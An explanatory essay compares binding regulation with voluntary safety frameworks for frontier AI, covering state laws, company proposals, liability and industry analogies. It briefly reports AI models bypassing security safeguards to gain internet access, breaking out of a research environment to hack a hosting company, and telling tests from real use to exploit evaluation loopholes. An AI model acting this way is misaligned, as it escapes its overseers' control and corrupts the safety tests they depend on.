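# Binding Regulation or Voluntary Frameworks for Frontier AI Safety, and How Rules Can Entrench Incumbents

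## Frontier models, safety frameworks and the forms that rules take

Frontier AI regulation is the body of promises, agreements and laws on how companies build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it began as safety policies that the leading developers wrote for themselves, and joint pledges they signed, from 2023 onward. Since 2024, legislators in Europe and a few American states have turned parts of those policies into legal duties. People disagree about how much further governments should go. Some want binding minimum standards, which are legal duties that every covered developer must meet or face a penalty. Others worry that a statute may fit next year's models badly, and would rely mainly on voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Critics of regulation also argue that safety rules cost small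 firms relatively more than large ones, and so protect the leading companies.

### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes frontier models as the most capable members of a wider class called foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many different applications. The report's examples from March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, o3 from OpenAI and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but newer models have since overtaken all three. Because the label is relative and the list changes quickly, legislators cannot easily write it into a statute. They instead use stand-ins such as the amount of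 computation used in training or the developer's revenue.

Few companies can afford to train at this level. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, listed the four biggest as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Meta and several Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Tencent, also build large general-purpose models. The small number matters politically because largely the same handful of companies has advised every government that drafted rules for frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of those rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

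Training produces a model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model. It can't control copies that are stolen, or copies that people download after it publishes the weights, as the makers of open-weight models do. Protection of weights is therefore a common demand. CSIS found security measures in eight of the nine laws, bills and frameworks it compared.

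### The harms in question

The debate concerns a few severe harms. In a June 2026 proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) named four risks: offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. Copyright, employment and the safety of children who use chatbots are separate questions, which legislators mostly deal with in separate laws.

One concern about frontier models is that they could find flaws in software and help attackers exploit them. This risk went from a forecast to a policy problem in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Another concern is that a model could guide someone without specialist training through work on biological or chemical weapons that used to need an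 expert.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developers set and they cannot reliably stop it. Small instances have occurred. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but people worry about similar behaviour in more capable systems.

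Anthropic includes automated AI research on the list because it could accelerate or amplify the other three items. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could already do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. He added that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive successive generations of AI by themselves, was not yet happening.

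Lawmakers list somewhat different risks. The American state bills also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the European Union's code for these models adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The state bills also quantify severity. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, specifies death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and CSIS reports that the current state bills specify more than $1 billion in damage. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of these harms is contested, and this accounts for part of the disagreement over rules.

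### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Companies have their own names for it (OpenAI calls its version a "preparedness framework"), and some legislators call it a "safety and security protocol". Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

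Most frameworks centre on if-then rules. If a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place before release. For example, testers measure before release whether a model could give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule this out for their new models and released them with additional safeguards. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, adding filters against dangerous biological requests and tighter protection for the model's weights. The companies added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger, although nobody had shown that a novice could build a weapon this way.

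Under Anthropic's proposal, each framework would at minimum identify the models it applies to, describe the tests and safeguards for each risk, name the corporate officer accountable for it, and explain how the company may change it. The last item is important because thresholds do little to constrain a company that can rewrite them the week before a release.

Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This problem affects laws that rely on the same tests as well as voluntary policies.

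### From company policy to licence

Companies and governments can choose among several instruments. They run roughly in this order, from the weakest to the strongest:

- A company's own policy. The developer writes its safety framework, judges whether it has complied, and can change the text.
- A joint public pledge. Several companies sign the same promise, as 20 did with the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No regulator enforces it, but outsiders can hold the signatories to a common text.
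- A voluntary agreement with a government. The company lets officials test a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- Mandatory disclosure. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and leaves the decision to release with them. California and New York have taken this route.
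- Mandatory outside testing. An independent body must examine the developer's models, or at least its compliance. Illinois requires a yearly audit of compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the other two states.
- A licence. The developer may not release a model until a public authority has approved it, much as a manufacturer needs approval for a new drug.

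People often use "third-party evaluation" for two different things, compliance audits and model tests. In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. Anthropic's proposal also calls for model tests, in which an outside evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and publish its own view of how dangerous they are.

Neither the three state laws nor the EU's AI Act requires a licence for frontier models. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, as CSIS notes, but the idea then lost support. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed something similar, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. This can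 fall short of licensing, because a developer could release a model unless an official objected, rather than having to wait for approval. Anthropic's detailed text also gives legislators options for narrowing the power, such as requiring the agency to go to court before imposing a remedy.

### Who writes the standard, and what a breach costs

"Binding or voluntary" sounds like one choice, but it combines two. Somebody has to write the standard, which may be the company or a public authority. And something, or nothing, has to happen to a company that breaks it. The answers can come in any combination:

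| | No legal penalty for a breach | Legal penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **The company writes the standard** | A developer's own safety framework | A law that makes developers publish and follow a framework of their own design |
| **A public authority writes the standard** | Government tests that companies join by choice | The duties in the EU AI Act; a licence |

Most of the confusion comes from cases that mix binding and voluntary elements. California's law requires a developer to publish a framework but lets the developer decide most of what goes into it. Anthropic's proposal, which keeps part of this structure, would require companies to "develop, publish, and follow" a framework and certify each year that they had done so, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. If these were the only rules, a developer could comply by promising little and keeping that promise. Under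 CAISI's agreements, by contrast, government evaluators examine the model, but no statute requires a developer to take part.

The EU combines binding rules with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a separate Code of Practice details how companies can meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that decline are still bound by the Act.

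People who say they want "binding rules" may therefore want different things. On September 16, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the leaders of the US Senate for mandatory, enforceable standards set by "the government, not AI companies", in a letter published by one of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). A law that penalised companies only for breaking frameworks they had designed themselves would not satisfy that request. A week earlier, Lehane, writing for OpenAI, conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and argued for democratically accountable standards instead. The company and its critics are closer on that principle than one might expect, though the coalition also says that voluntary transparency has already fallen short.

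### From the White House commitments to the calls of 2026

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made the first joint promises in July 2023, when they told the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, and the European Union enacted its AI Act a month later. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on July 6, 2026, and most of its act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. By then leading companies were asking for more regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic published its proposal for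 mandatory testing, and OpenAI issued a blueprint that urged Congress to build on the three states' measures. In September Lehane called for mandatory national requirements, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported the company's support for a specific plan. Leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12. On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards, and Amodei argued the same day that any federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements that states could exceed.

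The White House has mostly taken the opposite approach. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration recommended a light national framework that would preempt, or displace, state laws. Mythos led officials to consider requiring a government review of models before release, but the June 2026 order set up only a voluntary scheme. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

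CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. This may reflect sensible caution about a young technology, or it may mean that companies have in effect written their own regulation. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, pressed the second reading on September 12. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules to serve the industry. Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks asked. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January 2027, Lotz reports, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later ones. Those steps put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage,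 which counts against the crudest version of the charge. But a company can accept a short delay and still gain from rules that burden its rivals more, so the delay is weak evidence about motive.

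## The case for binding minimum standards

The argument for binding standards is about incentives, and it holds even if every company's leaders are sincere about safety. A developer collects the revenue from its model, but if the model helps someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, most of the losses fall on people who never did business with the developer. Economists call these external costs, and a company that weighs only its own costs and gains will spend too little on preventing them. Supporters of regulation add that the problem is worse in AI because the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a company owns, and because a company that slows down to be careful may lose customers to one that doesn't.

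The argument covers only some kinds of AI failure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt outsiders. When a chatbot invents a company policy, the customer suffers, and a developer that fixed the problem would win business. Competition therefore pushes companies towards reliability without any law. Precautions against rare disasters do not reliably win business, because buyers can hardly tell a model with a tiny chance of causing one from a model with none.

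### Why two companies may both skip care

Competition can lead companies to skip precautions even when those precautions would save them more than they cost. Suppose two companies split a market worth 10. Taking care, for instance by finishing dangerous-capability tests before release, costs a company 1. Skipping care costs it an average of 2 in accident losses, counting only the losses it bears itself. If only one company skips care, it gets to market sooner and takes 2 from its rival's share.

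| | B takes care | B skips care |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 2, B earns 5 |
| **A skips care** | A earns 5, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If both companies take care, each gets 5 from its half of the market and spends 1 on care, leaving 4. If only one takes care, the careless company gets 7 and loses 2 to accidents, leaving 5, while the careful one gets 3 and spends 1 on care, leaving 2. If neither takes care, each gets 5 and loses 2 to accidents, leaving 3.

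If B takes care, A earns 5 by skipping and 4 by taking care. If B skips, A earns 3 by skipping and 2 by taking care. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Skipping earns a company exactly 1 more whether or not its rival skips, so any fine above 1 makes taking care the better choice. With a fine of 1.5, a company that skips alone earns 3.5, less than the 4 it would earn if both took care. If its rival skips, it earns 2 by taking care and 1.5 by skipping. Both companies therefore take care, neither pays the fine, and each earns more than it did without the rule. A company can thus have a legitimate reason to ask for regulation, though critics suspect that the leading developers want protection from rivals.

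The private gain from skipping care is *s* + *c* − *a*, where *s* is the market share a company wins by skipping, *c* is the cost of care and *a* is the accident loss that the company itself bears. Here the gain is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A monopolist has no rival to take share from, so *s* is zero, the gain is −1, and it would take care without any rule. But if outsiders bore most of the losses and *a* fell to 0.5, the gain would be 0.5 and even the monopolist would skip. Racing and outside harm are separate reasons for a rule, and either can be enough. The fine only has to exceed the private gain, even if the harm to outsiders is enormous.

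The example assumes that the regulator detects every breach. If it caught one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed 4 to have the same effect. The regulator must also know what care consists of, and the care it demands must prevent accidents. Both companies must fall under the same law, since a foreign competitor outside it could take market share from them. The example also assumes that the companies choose only once. Companies that compete year after year might keep each other careful by threatening to retaliate, if each could see what the other was doing.

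The evidence on how large *s* is for frontier developers is indirect. Trout points to how much companies spend trying to lead. By one estimate, OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. He also cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey shows that researchers think their field neglects safety, but not that competition is the cause. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is evidence to the contrary, because the example predicts that no company would do this alone. Perhaps its leaders value things besides market share, or perhaps a delay of a few months does it little harm.

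### Lawsuits and insurance as substitutes

Someone could accept this argument and still doubt that a regulator is necessary. In the example, courts could replace the fine by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If liability raised a careless company's expected accident loss from 2 to anything above 3, both companies would take care. This would spare officials from specifying in advance which tests a developer must run. The developer, which knows its models best, would decide how to avoid being sued.

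Liability is a weak deterrent when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose carelessness creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that costs 1,000, for an expected harm of 10. A company with assets of 50 can lose no more than 50, so its own expected loss is only 0.5, and it will not spend 1 on precautions. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Trout asks which frontier developers fit that description, using as his benchmark a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on finances from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid, but several start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors or might have gone bankrupt. Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that the industry's main problem is not that developers can't pay. He expects that Sam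 Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and he regards the race for market share as a stronger influence. But his benchmark reflects what insurers can bear. A severe pandemic would cost far more than $20 billion, and every developer is judgment-proof for harm on that scale.

Lawsuits also cannot undo a biological attack or a loss of control, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title. And victims would have to prove which company's model had contributed to the harm.

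Insurance could supply some of the missing foresight. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers, charge more for risky conduct and refuse cover to companies that ignore good practice. But insurance also weakens the customer's motive to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard, so it reduces harm only where the insurer's supervision outweighs that effect. Specialised insurers and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases each plant's premium partly on what the inspectors find.

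Frontier developers have little insurance of this kind. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Insurers price known dangers fairly well, even with poor data, but they did badly with dangers nobody had considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the Covid pandemic. Some AI risks may also be dangers nobody has considered.

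Trout therefore wants the law to make the major developers buy insurance specifically for catastrophes, ideally from a single mutual, and to bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. A broad mandate with low limits would achieve much less, because insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from losses. He also favours strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault. If courts only ask whether a defendant followed normal industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry has little reason to improve that practice. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund his research. His proposal would replace government tests with an insurer's inspections, but it is still a binding rule, because Congress or a state would have to compel developers to take part.

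### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

If compensation for harm can't be relied on, the alternative is to check models beforehand. Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or used badly. Supporters of binding rules also cite nuclear power, where a single failure can harm people far from the plant.

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States must obtain a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It has to show, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets published standards. It must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. A passenger's risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen more than tenfold since the 1970s, and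 American carriers had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

Regulators deserve only part of the credit for safer flying. Jet engines, weather radar and flight simulators all helped, and airlines have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, since most of the victims are their own customers. Private engineers also developed a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA made it compulsory on large airliners in the mid-1970s, including those of carriers that might not have paid for it otherwise, and crashes of that type then fell sharply. Certification has also failed, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, after the FAA had delegated much of the checking to the manufacturer.

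The evidence that rules saved lives is more direct for medicines. A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people, and must then show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because there was too little evidence that it was safe. Doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries were already prescribing it to pregnant women, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The United States recorded about 17 cases, some of them from samples the manufacturer had given doctors. Because the drug was on sale in other countries during the same period, most of the difference comes from the FDA's refusal. Trials do miss rarer harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after it passed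 trials, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Economists also dispute how many patients die waiting for good drugs.

Nuclear regulators require a licence to build a reactor and to operate it. The applicant must show that the plant would withstand specified accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. No accident at an American commercial reactor has killed a member of the public through radiation. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable containment. This contrast supports the licensing rules, though the Soviet design was also less stable, and the American industry created its own inspection body after 1979. Japan also licensed its reactors, but its rules did not prevent the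 Fukushima disaster of 2011. Major accidents are too rare for anyone to measure precisely how much of the safety record is due to the rules.

### What the comparison leaves out

All of these regulators can measure what they regulate. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators recover flight recorders from most crashes. In drug trials, researchers count deaths and side effects in thousands of patients. Reactors have few accidents, but engineers can measure temperature, pressure and radiation, and calculate what happens when a pump stops.

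Loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement are among the most serious dangers of frontier AI, but Khan notes that researchers have no accepted way to measure either, and that even tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons lack agreed methods. Rules also need definitions that are hard to settle. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials had still not decided which incidents count. Khan expects the same trouble defining a "critical safety incident" in AI. Some models can also tell a test from real use, a problem that aircraft inspectors don't face.

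Supporters of regulation can reasonably answer that officials began licensing reactors in the 1950s with almost no accident data, and made up for it with wide safety margins and containment buildings. The requirement to demonstrate that reactors were safe helped produce the science needed to do so. The same could happen with AI if developers had to prove a model was safe before releasing it. But early nuclear engineers could calculate how much heat a core would produce and build for more than that, while nobody yet knows what a comparable margin would be for a model that might deceive its developer.

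Amodei estimates that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he wants that process to speed up for medicines that AI helps to discover. Developers replace frontier models within months. A process as slow as drug approval would amount to a ban on new models, and the safety record of medicines doesn't automatically carry over to a much faster check.

The lack of measurements weakens some binding duties more than others. A cap on a model's risk depends on a way to measure that risk, but a legislature can already require a company to publish its test results, protect its model weights and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Khan considers disclosure and whistleblower protection the easiest provisions to enact, because existing statutes offer templates.

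### Amodei's reasons for going beyond disclosure

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he once gave weight to these doubts. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or escape human control, but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

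Amodei reports that when Anthropic bound itself to a fixed list of requirements in its own safety framework, items that mattered very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Statutes are harder to rewrite than company policies. For that reason, he had mixed feelings about California's vetoed SB 1047, and Anthropic went on to support laws that required disclosure. Their purpose was partly to collect evidence so that legislators could later write narrower and better rules.

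Amodei now thinks the evidence exists. He points mainly to Mythos and its effect on cybersecurity, which he thinks proves that AI models matter to national security. He expects biological risks to follow soon and serious problems with autonomous systems not long after. Mythos's cyber capabilities have been demonstrated, so they directly support binding rules on cyber risk. But Amodei is still forecasting the biological and autonomy risks, so the objection he accepted in 2024 still partly applies to them.

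His remedy is the aviation-style regime of mandatory outside testing. Anthropic set out four findings that would let a government agency block a release:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

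The agency could then seek fines, forbid further releases until the company fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, to prevent officials from favouring or punishing particular companies. But the agency would then depend on evaluators to report risks, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

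The proposal became narrower when Anthropic turned it into a bill. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the October draft would have let the government block a model that imminently risked casualties or damage on the scale that the state bills specify. Imminence is hard to show before release, because a test might show that a model could help an attacker but would rarely show that an attack was close. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Amodei foresees stricter rules later, if models come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

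### OpenAI's call and the power to block

OpenAI reached a similar position in September. Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The rules would apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories and exempt start-ups. Developers would have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent and notify any organisation whose security a model had breached during development or testing. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, much as Amodei had.

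The two companies differ over what happens after a bad test result. Lehane referred Congress to OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

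Khan judges that this makes the "mandatory" evaluation nearly advisory, and that it would bind least when CAISI was busiest. In the two-company example, a published warning works like a fine only if the customers it drives away and any later damages cost the developer more than it gains by releasing anyway. Under the law in 1960, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete. CAISI would face a similar deadline without her power to refuse. OpenAI's design avoids giving one government office control over what companies may publish, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. OpenAI also rejects blanket immunity from lawsuits, but has not said what standard of care the courts should apply.

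Congress has since moved towards the stronger version. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals, all of which would let the government block unsafe models (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

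Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. None of the three would displace stronger state laws, which avoids a danger Khan saw in OpenAI's blueprint, that Congress might override state laws years before the federal tests were ready. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately allow emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. By then, developers will probably have replaced today's models more than once.

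## The case for voluntary and flexible frameworks

A person can accept that a frontier model might cause a disaster and still doubt that Congress should write safety requirements for it now. Legislators would have to specify how developers must prevent harms that nobody has yet seen, in words that still fit two years later. A mistake in a statute would bind every company until the legislature fixed it, whereas a mistake in one company's policy affects only that company. Some opponents of regulation also think people exaggerate the danger. Sacks called the fears a "panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). The doubts about legislating now apply even if he is wrong.

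### What officials know, and when

Friedrich Hayek, whom Amodei cites, argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and never reaches a central planner. In frontier AI, most of the knowledge is held by a few companies, but regulators still lack it. A developer's engineers know which safeguards failed in testing and how the model behaved before anyone outside the company saw it. Officials find out later, if the company tells them, and by then the engineers may have changed their methods. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

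Lorica also asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. Engineers already use coding agents to improve the software that trains the next model, and an agent can run experiments and pick the best results. A narrow definition would miss the dangerous cases, while a broad one would outlaw much ordinary engineering.

*Regulatory Markets*, a proposal for a system between government regulation and self-regulation, calls officials' lack of technical knowledge the "technical deficit" of conventional rules. It also describes a "democratic deficit" in industry standards, since the public has no control over the companies that write them. Officials' ignorance is a good reason to get information from developers, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

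Amodei's other worry is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's harms are obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1910 could have prepared for the car cheaply if they had foreseen suburbs and traffic jams, but by 1970, when planners could see both, there was no cheap way to rebuild the cities.

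The dilemma does not by itself favour waiting, because the difficulty of changing a technology later is a reason to act early. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Scott Singer was the lead writer of this report and of part of the California report.

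Opponents of early rules add that laws become entrenched too. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed to protect the environment but which has delayed clean-energy projects. Full reviews under the act sometimes take more than four or five years, and lawsuits add to the delay. AI policies may also become outdated quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force, published less than two years earlier (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

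### What waiting is worth

The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours light regulation, argues that a government can gain by waiting, because it can still act later with better information. Suppose a proposed safety rule is equally likely to be well or badly designed, and that everyone will know which in a year. A good rule is worth 10 over its life and a bad one −8, so enacting the rule permanently now is worth (10 − 8)/2 = 1 on average. A legislature that waits will enact the rule only if it is good. If a year's delay reduces a good rule's value by 2, waiting is worth (10 − 2)/2 = 4 on average.

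A temporary rule can do better than either. If the rule expires after a year unless the legislature renews it, and a bad rule does 1 unit of harm in that year, enacting it is worth (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. The center recommends these expiry dates, called sunset provisions, and mandatory periodic reviews. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticizes many state AI laws for having no sunset clause and doing too little to collect evidence on whether they work. His example is a proposal to make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Users might learn to ignore the reminders.

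The result depends on the expected harm from the unprotected year. If that exceeds 8, even the permanent rule is better than waiting, and a realistic chance of catastrophe could push it well past that. Waiting also gains nothing if nobody learns anything meanwhile, so a government that wants to wait needs some way of collecting evidence.

### A threshold that would have missed DeepSeek

California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how quickly a legal test can become outdated. The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, and cost more than $100 million to produce. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics warned that a test based only on these measures could eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with worrying capabilities.

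The second prediction came true within four months of the veto. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, one of the California report's examples of a frontier model. By DeepSeek's figures, the model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters per token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate training computation as six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 3 percent of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the main training run at under $6 million.

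This criticism of the bill is fair but limited. Nobody has shown that R1 could have caused the kind of disaster SB 1047 was meant to prevent, so leaving it out might not have reduced safety. The $100 million condition would also have kept cheap, routine models exempt as the price of computation fell. The final text let a state agency revise the FLOP figure starting in 2027, but the new limit would still have had to be a quantity of computation. In a separate paper, the Carnegie Endowment warns that a regulator may find such criteria difficult to update even if it has the power to do so.

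Laws about conduct can age better than laws about a technology's inner workings. When a political consultant used a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 statute against unsolicited recorded calls. Wildeford reports a $6 million fine for the consultant and $1 million for the company that transmitted the calls. Lorica would rely on existing law in each industry by default. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at frontier developers.

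But industry regulators can't address every risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A hospital or banking regulator could have done little about it, because no hospital or bank was using the models. Lorica is cautious about new regulation but supports concrete security requirements for the places where developers train and test models.

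### How a company's habit becomes law

Supporters of voluntary frameworks often see them as an early stage of law. Wildeford describes the usual sequence, which starts when one company adopts a policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Other companies then make similar joint pledges, learn which practices work, and drop the rest. The remaining practices become industry norms, and legislators can then require them of every company, with some evidence that compliance is possible.

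Courts can enforce an industry norm before any legislature acts. In a negligence case, the person harmed must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges and juries often look at what similar companies do to decide what was reasonable. If most frontier developers test before release whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skipped the test and whose model then contributed to an attack would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. Wildeford cites the legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think existing law could cover careless development, AI systems that pursue goals in harmful ways, and a failure to guard against misuse.

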